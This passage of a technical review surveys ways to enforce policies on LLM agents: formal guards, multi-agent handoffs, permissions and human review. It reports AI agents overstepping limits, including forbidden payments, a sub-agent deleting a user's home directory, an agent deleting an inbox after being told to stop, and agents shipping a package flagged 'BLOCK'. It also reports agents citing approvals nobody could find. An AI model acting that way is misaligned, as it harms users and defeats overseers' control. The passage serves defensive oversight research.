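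### Simpler ways to write the checks

Engineers can write the guards by hand. Yu and colleagues cite *Reason Less, Verify More*, in which four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, 16 hand-written rules reached 42.8% in single attempts, compared with 47.6% for the compiled set. The comparison doesn't include the work of preparing the compiler's conditions. For a policy as short as the airline's, writing a few important guards by hand is a reasonable start.

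*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check, and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, prompt the user to approve the payment. The response can also be to stop, take a different action, or have the model review its plan. The checks take milliseconds.

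AgentSpec guarantees the response only when a rule exists and its condition works. Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 to write rules for simulated robots. Of what these rules flagged, 96% was dangerous (precision), but they caught only 71% of the dangers (recall). Reviewers of model-written rules should therefore spend as much time looking for missing rules as checking the existing ones.

A model can also write the guard as ordinary program code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model first matches policy clauses to tools and invents examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The system turns these examples into tests, then has a model write and revise the code until the code passes or the attempts run out. The researchers wrote 61 separate tests to score the finished guards. The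 best code passed 82% when people had matched the clauses to tools and 75% when a model had.

The automatic guards raised success from 45% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. These tasks can't be used to measure how often the guards block permitted requests, which is a serious omission because the generated guards tested by Kang and colleagues blocked many permitted changes.

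### Checking policies with formal tools

Cedar is a language for access rules, with tools that can check them mathematically. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar. A program checked each draft for syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model judged whether it matched the original text. The Cedar version covered more of the policy than earlier guards, which people had written for 23 of the 88 rules.

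When Mondl and colleagues applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs of ordinary medical tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. The agents may have broken the policy that often, or the rules may have been too strict. It is unclear which, because the study didn't measure how many tasks agents could still complete. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn off a guard that gets in the way too often.

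Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't enforce rules about the order of actions on its own. *Sapien* (2026) describes a different language for such rules. Each policy defines the permitted sequences of tool calls, and the guard allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could still become a permitted sequence.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger of an overly strict policy more directly. Before a model writes the Cedar policy, a person or another model approves a set of small requirements. The software uses these to calculate a "floor", the requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", the most that it may allow. For basic economy tickets, the floor would include a cabin upgrade on the same flights, and the ceiling would exclude a change of flight.

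The Cedar tools then check every possible request within the given vocabulary, not only a list of test cases. If the policy is too strict or too lenient, the tools produce a request that the policy handles wrongly, and the model tries again. The compiled basic economy rule from NOMOS would fail this check if the reviewer had approved the upgrade as part of the floor.

Some systems use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. According to Yu and colleagues, Winston and colleagues translate a policy into such conditions with help from a model and a person, then run the solver on every tool call. The solver can handle combinations of conditions that are awkward to check one at a time, but it adds work to each call and checks only the conditions in the translation.

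### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest formal guarantee of the systems discussed here. The system expresses policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs. A policy can refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it.

Their main theorem states that any call the guard's decision code allows satisfies the formal policy. Lean checks the proof when the engineer builds the policy, so the guard needs no new proof for each call. The guard blocks a call if information is missing or malformed. This avoids the weakness of NOMOS's forbidding rules, which let a call through when a fact is unknown.

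The policies for the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines. A language model helped draft them, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs without the guard and, as the theorem implies, none with it.

This is a far lower starting rate than the 234 violations in 250 airline runs with gemma-4-26B. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also counted violations differently. Sankar and colleagues left out confirmations because they couldn't check them in the unguarded runs, while the NOMOS study required a new confirmation for each change. Neither number is a general estimate of how often agents break rules.

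The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with LeanGuard when its refusals included explanations, a difference that could be chance. The success rate on retail tasks fell more, from 73.9% to 66.0%. Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped. Sankar and colleagues don't report how much these rules contributed to the retail drop.

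Explaining a refusal seems to help. When the guard returned the broken rule and a suggested next step, the agents later completed 48 blocked actions properly, compared with 34 when it returned only a notice that the call had not run. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. If a flight change is blocked for lack of confirmation, the guard should therefore prompt the agent to ask for it.

The researchers also tested whether Lean could correct a blocked call automatically. In recorded runs, it found a permitted version of 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong argument. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. But a correction that satisfies the policy may not be what the customer wants. The agents also never received these corrections during their runs.

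In tests with malicious instructions, LeanGuard and NOMOS both stopped most attacks that depended on tool calls, but they sometimes interfered heavily with legitimate work.

The table summarises the main differences between the approaches.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What people must prepare | Work at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written guards | Nothing beyond what the engineer has tested | The rules and their tests | Fixed code |
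| AgentSpec | The chosen response follows when a rule applies | The rules and the code for each condition | Milliseconds |
| Generated guard code | At best, that the code passes the model's own tests | A review of the clauses matched to each tool | Fixed code |
| NOMOS | Each rule is free of the known structural defects | A list of conditions and the code for each | Microseconds |
| AutoCedar | The policy stays between the approved floor and ceiling | A review of many small requirements, by a person or a model | A Cedar check |
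| Solver | An allowed call meets the formal conditions | A guided translation of the policy | A run of the solver |
| LeanGuard | An allowed call satisfies the formal policy | A formal policy, corrected by hand | Fixed code with a proof behind it |

All of these leave the main decision to fixed code, unlike a model verifier. Yu and colleagues built a verifier similar to Kang and colleagues' and found that it did about as well as NOMOS on airline tasks, but the average run took 74% longer.

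### Why a proof doesn't settle what the policy means

A company writes its intention down as a policy, and someone then translates the policy into formal rules. The proof in LeanGuard rules out a mismatch between those rules and the code that enforces them, but the rules may still differ from what the company meant.

Vatsa and colleagues give an example from a music-sharing service, where members of a band may download the tracks on its album. One translation of this rule gives each user a role and lets anyone with the role "band member" download the tracks, so members of any band could download the album. Another checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. Both are valid Cedar, and once a reviewer has approved the first, no later check can show that it is wrong.

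AutoCedar's results give a rough measure of how often a policy passes every formal check but differs from the one intended. The test started from 200 formal policies. A language model described each one in ordinary prose, and AutoCedar tried to recover the original from that description. It produced a verified policy in 197 cases, but only 178 of these allowed exactly the same requests as the original. Some of the differences in the other 19, or about 10%, may come from details that the prose left open. When the same model wrote policies directly, without AutoCedar, it matched the original in only 132 cases.

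LeanGuard has the same limit in practice. A language model that checked LeanGuard's runs against the original policies still flagged 88 of them. Some of the flags were mistakes. Others concerned requirements that nobody had written in Lean, such as when to transfer a customer to a person. In a few cases, the software that recorded the customer's consent made an error, such as leaving out the most the customer was willing to pay. The theorem assumes that these records are correct.

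The best protection is a set of example requests, each with a verdict that the person responsible for the policy writes before seeing the compiled rules. The table applies this to the basic economy rule from NOMOS, assuming each request meets all the other rules.

| Request | Intended verdict | Compiled rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change the flight on an economy ticket | Allow | Allow |
| Change the flight on a basic economy ticket | Block | Block |
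| Upgrade a basic economy ticket and keep the flights | Allow | Block |
| Change a basic economy flight before the agent has read the reservation | Block | Allow |
| Change the flight on a ticket upgraded from basic economy | The airline has to decide | Allow, if the record shows only the current cabin |

These five requests reveal two errors and an open question, although the rule had passed both the structural checks and the replay. An engineer can rerun the requests whenever the policy or the booking tools change. If the person responsible for the policy can't give a verdict, the clause should go back to the loophole audit before anyone writes code for it.

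## Applying constraints across a whole team of agents

A guard usually checks one tool call at a time, using facts from one agent's conversation. In a team, several agents can each make a call that their own guard correctly allows, but the calls together can break the airline's rules. Preventing this requires a record that all the guards share.

### Three failures on the airline desk

Suppose the airline lets its agents refund up to $200 per booking without a supervisor. The booking agent refunds $150 for a seat the passenger paid for and never got, and the compensation agent refunds $120 for a delay. Each guard compares only its own agent's refund with the limit, so both go through and the passenger receives $270. The guards would catch this if they added each proposed refund to a running total stored with the reservation and compared the sum with the limit. The database also has to check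 and update the total in a single step, or two agents acting at once could both read a total of zero and have their refunds approved.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy for a coding agent that keeps a running total of edited lines not yet covered by a clean security scan. The policy blocks further edits once the total passes 1,000. The agent can overshoot that limit by one large edit. This does little harm because a scan will still follow, but if a limit on refunds worked the same way, the overpaid money would be harder to recover.

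In the second case, one agent upgrades a passenger's basic economy ticket to economy, and another agent, answering a later message from her, changes the flight. A guard that reads only the current cabin allows this. If the airline follows the strict reading of its policy, the guard needs the reservation's full history, including changes that other agents made. Even then, the guard blocks the flight change only after the passenger has paid for the upgrade, so the agent that sells the upgrade should have to tell her first that she won't be able to change her flights.

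The third case concerns consent. A passenger asks what a Friday flight would cost, and the orchestrator writes to the booking agent, "Passenger is happy with Friday, go ahead." Software often puts an orchestrator's brief where a customer's message would appear in a sub-agent's input, so a guard that checks there for the user's agreement will count the brief as consent. The shared record has to show who wrote each message, and the rule has to accept only the passenger's own agreement to this particular change. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote looks for confirmation in the user's messages, but it accepts one from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if it concerned a different reservation.

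### Rules lost when one agent briefs another

A rule can also fail because it never reaches the agent that acts. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which a user asks for some work but withholds permission for the final step. For example, the user asks the agents to check and draft a batch of vendor payments but not to pay any before approval. The agents have tools for both preparing and making the payments. The tests include no attacker or planted error.

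The table shows averages for five models. In the teams with supervisors, each supervisor divides the work and passes it down, and only the workers at the bottom use the tools.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Two to eight peers, no supervisor | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervision, two workers | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels, four workers | 11.7% | 98.1% |
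| Three levels, eight workers | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the rewriting of the request. A peer that receives the request acts on the user's own words, while a worker under a supervisor gets a restatement. More than 70% of the rule losses they found happened at the first handoff. The number of workers doesn't explain the increase, since eight peers rarely overstepped.

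Lost rules seem to explain only some of the forbidden actions. In the study's three-level teams, Qwen3.7 Plus took a forbidden action in 33.5% of tasks, but the language model that judged the handoffs found a weakened or missing rule in only 1.3%. The judge had found 83% of the losses that people marked in a sample, so it probably didn't miss enough to explain the gap. Most of the workers that broke a rule seem to have had it in their brief, so repeating it in every brief would not have stopped them.

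GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. When it filled every role, the rule weakened or disappeared in 44.7% of tasks, but under supervision the workers took a forbidden action in only 1.0%. When Sol supervised workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the workers took a forbidden action in 24.9% of tasks, compared with an average of 9.4% for all-Nano teams. A company that saves money by having a strong model supervise cheap ones may therefore get more violations than if it used the cheap model throughout. Testing the two models separately would not reveal this risk, because each overstepped in 1% of tasks or fewer when it worked alone.

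*AppSci-Bench* (2026) sorts such failures into three kinds: the orchestrator never obtained the information, it had the information but left it out of the brief, or the sub-agent received the information and still made a mistake. In one run, the orchestrator left out the name of the field that held a contract, so the sub-agent wrote a compliance program that never read the contract it was meant to review. An airline that sorts its rule violations this way will know whether to change the intake questions, the brief or the guard.

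Rewording a rule can do as much harm as omitting it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,296 runs in which a reviewer had correctly spotted an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval. Another model call then wrote a handoff to an executor, which acted on it without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff mentioned the approval but called it "a formality", and the executor asked to send the document.

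When the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding intact, the executor never chose a forbidden action. When it left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the restriction was no longer binding in 76.7% of runs, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. After several rounds of summarising, the restriction was no longer binding in 97.2% of runs, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Ordinary handoffs should do better, because the researchers designed these conditions to put pressure on the rule and told the executor not to let mere caveats stop it.

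They also repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four facts: that the action must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced the rate almost as much, to 1.6%, but the handoff would have remained just as misleading to the next agent that read it. At the airline desk, the eligibility agent could send every refusal as a form with these four facts. For a basic economy ticket, the agent would forbid the flight change, give the fare rule as the reason, name the supervisor who can make an exception, and permit a cabin upgrade on the same flights.

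### Rules lost in a summary

An agent can lose a rule without any handoff. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called context compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested its effect on seven models, each working alone. An early message set a rule, such as a ban on email to outside addresses. The agent then did unrelated work, the software summarised the conversation, and the user asked for the forbidden action.

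No model broke the rule while it was still in view. After a summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. The summaries were deliberately short, which made the problem worse. In a separate test, the violation rate fell from 28% with a 15-word limit to 7% with a 300-word limit.

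Violations rose most for company rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with only six for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. The violation rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An orchestrator's brief is also a summary, so an airline should test the model that writes the briefs at least as carefully as the models that act on them.

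Chen fixed this by having the software copy the rule unchanged into the agent's input after every summary, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Violations also did not increase when rules were in the system instructions, which the software did not summarize. The airline's written policy is therefore fairly safe if it is placed there. Rules that arrive during the conversation are at risk, such as a passenger's instruction to spend no more than $300. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four leading models on long research and programming tasks. Summaries kept what the agent could reread from disk but dropped some of the rules that it could not.

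### Contracts at the handoff

Maat, a system from the company SynWe, uses fixed code, with no language model, to compare each handoff with a contract, a file of the facts and limits that the whole workflow must respect. Unlike the claim tracking described earlier, Maat doesn't try to judge whether statements in ordinary prose are true.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system with seven gates. They check the plan, check that each handoff is complete, set how thorough the checks should be, keep agents within their roles, watch for agents that have stopped working properly, cut off agents that keep failing, and compare names, prices and identities from one handoff to the next. Business rules, such as limits on discounts and payouts, sit on top of the gates. In one test, the consistency gate stopped a product listed at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 in three online shops. In another, a business rule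 stopped a €1,310 insurance payout when the contract allowed only €810.

Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with six to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 522 trials compared teams with no checks, teams with warnings only, and teams that Maat could stop. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. But three of the scoring programs counted any early stop as a success, even when the agents had done nothing wrong.

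For the corrected version of September 2026, Elina read all 94 stops by hand. Of these, 45 caught planted defects, 13 caught real defects, one was a reasonable request for help, and 35 (37%) were false alarms. If each false alarm counts as failed work, the teams with Maat did worse than the unchecked teams in four of the six workflows. Excluding the runs with false alarms, scores improved by 8% to 29% in five workflows and hardly changed in software development. The benefit depends on whether SynWe has fixed the false alarms. Replays of saved runs suggest that the fixes work, but Elina had not yet repeated the live trials.

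Maat also misses any falsehood that breaks none of its rules. If the intake agent wrongly writes "economy" and every later agent repeats it, the cabin stays consistent across handoffs. To catch the error, the contract would have to include the cabin from the reservation record. Elina doesn't publish how SynWe builds its contracts, so other teams can copy the idea more easily than the system.

### Tracing an action back to its cause

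Addressing the consent problem requires a record of which message led to which action. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, keeps this record for the whole team. It represents each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow to every later event that it may have influenced. Before an action runs, a monitor follows the arrows back from it and applies the policy to everything it finds. The policy is written in Datalog, a database language suited to queries about long chains of links.

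The graph covers all the agents, so a rule can require that an approval came from a particular person or tool and reached the agent about to act. However, the graph counts everything in a model's input as a cause of its output, whether or not it had any effect, so a strict rule about untrusted text will block some harmless actions. On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, a FORGE policy that traced where each instruction came from almost eliminated attacks hidden in documents, but completion of ordinary tasks dropped from 83.7% to 62.5%.

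The only measured test on a team used MALADE, five agents that assess whether a drug is linked to a health problem. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before it could query a US government database of drug labels, and the approval applied only to that agent's current session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Every answer was correct in both conditions. With FORGE, the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59, because agents had to go back for approval after a refusal.

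FORGE first circulated as PCAS, and *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that this version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The current gains on the full airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench are smaller, partly because these results measure completed tasks. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^4 fell from 76% to 68%.

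### Permissions that can only narrow

Security engineers have long recommended that delegation never add permissions, so a sub-agent should have no more than the agent that called it. Some agent software passes on all of an agent's permissions by default. For example, the instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, let sub-agents inherit the parent agent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them.

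Xu and colleagues describe an accident from July 2026, in which a user asked OpenAI's coding tool Codex to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the accident to an agent with full access to the file system. Limiting the agent's permission to the project directory would have prevented it.

But narrowing permissions works badly when the agents decide how much to narrow them. In *MasDrift*, a separate model read the user's request and marked each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval, or forbidden. *MasDrift* compared two ways to use these permissions. In one, every handoff carried a copy that the delegating agent could tighten but not loosen. In the other, the permissions stayed outside the team, and a monitor checked each tool call against the originals.

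The copies passed along with the handoffs stopped every forbidden action, but they also blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors couldn't foresee which tools their workers would need, so they removed too many. Checking against the original version blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls and changed completion by no more than 4.5 points, but it let some forbidden actions through. In these runs, the software automatically approved every confirmation request. Real users would sometimes refuse, and too many requests would overload them.

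An airline with fixed roles can avoid the problem by setting the permissions itself. The eligibility agent only needs to read records. The booking agent needs to change one reservation for the passenger in the current conversation, and the compensation agent needs to issue certificates up to the limit. Xu and colleagues didn't test permissions that people set for each role, but such permissions would not depend on a supervisor's guess.

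### Shared budgets and circuit breakers

Some failures involve no forbidden call. Shekkizhar and colleagues found teams of agents that sent one another questions in an endless loop. A step limit on each agent is a weak defence. If an orchestrator has 20 steps and starts five sub-agents with 20 steps each, the team can take 120 steps, and more if the sub-agents start others. The limit should apply to the passenger's whole request, with every agent's steps counting towards it. Limits on tokens and refunds should work the same way.

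A limit also needs a safe way to stop. If the agents reach it after the upgrade but before a permitted flight change, the passenger has paid for the upgrade but still has the old flight. The software should set aside enough steps to finish or undo a change it has started, and pass the case to a person if it can do neither. The limit also shouldn't be very tight, because running out of tokens caused most of the multi-agent team's losses in Yang and Shi's customer-service tests.

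A circuit breaker stops sending work to an agent that has failed several times in a row. In Elina's separate test, Maat's breaker always tripped when an agent kept failing and never tripped on a healthy workflow. It cut costs by about 37% in the failing case. In the main trials, however, the breaker's count of earlier failures carried over into new trials and made the checks too strict, which caused 22 of the 35 false alarms. An airline should reset the count between unrelated requests, unless the failures come from a shared fault such as a broken booking system.

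### How little of the evidence comes from teams

Nearly all the evidence for guards comes from single agents. In the main tests of PolicyGuard, NOMOS and LeanGuard, one agent worked with one simulated customer. Palumbo and colleagues ran 1,968 guarded trials with single agents on τ²-bench and 15 with a team. Maat was used as the guard in 174 team trials, all with one model. The comparison by Xu and colleagues is far larger, but its rules came from a user's single request, which is much simpler than an airline's policy.

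None of these studies tested a refund limit shared between agents or an upgrade by one agent followed by a flight change by another. An airline can test both, along with the consent case, by scripting the requests and running them with and without the shared record. The tests should also include permitted requests, such as two refunds that together stay within the limit, because access to more history also gives a guard more grounds for refusal.

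### Agents that belong to different organisations

All these controls depend on one company being able to see and change the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the country's industry department, considers systems where no single company can do this. It sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The table applies the tiers to the airline.

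| Tier | Example | Who sets the rules | Who sees the record | What needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The desk's own agents | The airline | The airline | Nothing outside the airline |
| Federated governance | A booking platform shared with hotels and travel agencies | The members together | Each member sees its own part, unless they agree on a common log | Joint spending limits, proof of approval, who can stop a transaction |
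| Open environments | A passenger's own AI assistant contacts the desk | No single authority | Each side sees only its own part | Common standards for identifying agents and whom they act for |

Reid and colleagues point out that with each tier, the available controls depend less on the company itself and more on shared frameworks and public infrastructure. For example, a shared refund limit within the desk takes one column in a database. If a travel agency can also refund the same trip, the two companies have to agree on a common reference number, where to keep the total, and which of them pays if the total is wrong.

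An agent can ignore a message from another organisation's agent unless its own system enforces the message. In one scenario studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and sent "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped the package anyway. In other runs, agents reported approvals that nobody could find, or acted on approvals that had expired. The organisations can agree that a release or payment tool will run only with a valid approval that names the action and has an expiry date. They can also have the software compare both sides' records before a deal becomes final, since the researchers found joint filings that contradicted each other.

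The airline can guard its own booking system and check what its agents disclose, whatever the other side does. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated such a check with agents that served one person in different relationships. When the agent for the person's manager asked about a meeting, the first reply mentioned doctor's appointments. A monitor rejected it, and the second reply gave only the free times. This check can miss some disclosures because a language model judged whether a reply revealed too much.

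Consent is simpler to protect. If a passenger's assistant tells the desk that she accepts a $90 fare difference, the airline can send her a link to the confirmation button described earlier and change the booking only after she presses the button herself.

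## Placing human review where it can work

Several of the airline's cases end up with a human reviewer, including the basic economy upgrade, the delayed passenger's certificate, and a cancellation for a reason the insurance may not cover. Most agent software can pause and ask someone for approval. It is harder to choose which requests a person should review and to present them so that the reviewer can judge them well.

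### What a person adds

A supervisor with authority over the policy can resolve its ambiguities. For the upgrade question, she can decide what the airline means and apply the same answer to the next passenger.

A human reviewer can also judge whether to make an exception. Code can allow only the exceptions someone foresaw, and a passenger trying to reach a funeral may have a good case that nobody listed. Finally, the reviewer can take responsibility for a decision, for example by explaining to her manager or a court why she approved a $900 refund. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had the facts, enough time and the power to refuse. Otherwise she takes the blame for a decision the software effectively made.

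People are much less useful for spotting plainly forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

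Anthropic sells the product and published the result to justify a change in its default settings, and the testers were not risking their own code. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a company should leave plain violations to automated checks and reserve human reviewers for questions of judgment.

### When a person can step in

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits and discussed the plan before the agent did any work, then monitored it live and reviewed the result. Once an agent has a task, a company can involve a person in four main ways.

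| Form of review | What the person decides | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether one tool call may run | Rare actions that are hard to undo | Requests become routine, and one call may not show what earlier calls did |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the intended steps make sense | Long tasks with several connected changes | The agent may depart from the plan |
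| Review after the fact | Whether finished actions were right | Frequent actions that are easy to reverse | The harm has already happened |
| Power to stop a run | Whether the agents should continue | Failures that nobody foresaw | Someone has to notice in time |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't show that people catch more errors in plans. An approved plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. A guard could compare each tool call with the plan and ask the user again when they differ.

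The timing of a review request also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the final result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm at intermediate points. At the airline desk, the supervisor should see an upgrade request before the passenger pays the fare difference. If the supervisor sees only the flight change that follows and refuses it, the passenger is left with an upgrade she didn't want.

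A stop control has to work outside the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A typed "stop" is more text for the model to process, so the control has to cut off every agent's access to tools and cancel pending calls. It can't prevent very fast accidents, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

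### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how many requests users should have refused.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or run the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In an earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

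*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents' handling of users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Actions had run on automatic approval in 80, and the approval prompt gave the user too little information in 31. For example, a prompt may request approval to run a script without showing what the script will do.

Reviewers may also approve agents' work more readily over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

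Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and comment less.

### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

One cause is the number of requests. In Anthropic's test, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in these studies. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who always clicked quickly.

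Yan found no benefit from asking people to review fewer actions in a short session. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group reviewed only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven.

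Participants spent only two or three minutes on their decisions, so fatigue may not have had time to set in. The result also shows that people can approve almost half of the questionable actions even when a filter selects every one for review. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a user might well want the $12 travel insurance the assistant suggested.

Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the basic checks didn't detect the fault, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

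A company therefore can't find poor reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. The time they spend is a somewhat better clue. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

Summaries can also hide important facts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One participant believed the agent's log when it said that three items had been added to a food order, but the cart contained only two. In a later study with another 12 people, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed errors.

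Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. The airline could have the same problem with a summary such as "Eligibility confirmed, fare difference paid, flight changed". Each step looks sensible, but the summary leaves out that the airline sold the ticket as basic economy.

The last cause is loss of skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. She argued that as machines take over routine work, people get less of the practice they need to step in when a machine fails. At the airline, a supervisor who no longer handles bookings herself may stop noticing an unusual fare.

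Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how fast reviewers of agents lose skill. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise a series of actions while it works.

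The study by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some evidence that skill matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden faults and beginners 16.7%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Knowing the underlying work therefore seems to matter more than knowing the tool, but the study can't show whether reviewers lose that knowledge over time.

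### A simulation of a tired reviewer

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a reviewer could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with 125 actions a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was:

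r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she tires. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 50% at the fiftieth and a minimum of 20% at the sixty-fifth.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed with full review |
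|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing every action was worse than leaving out those with the lowest scores. When the guard sent less than the best share of actions for review, too many dangerous ones ran unreviewed, and when it sent more, the extra requests tired the reviewer.

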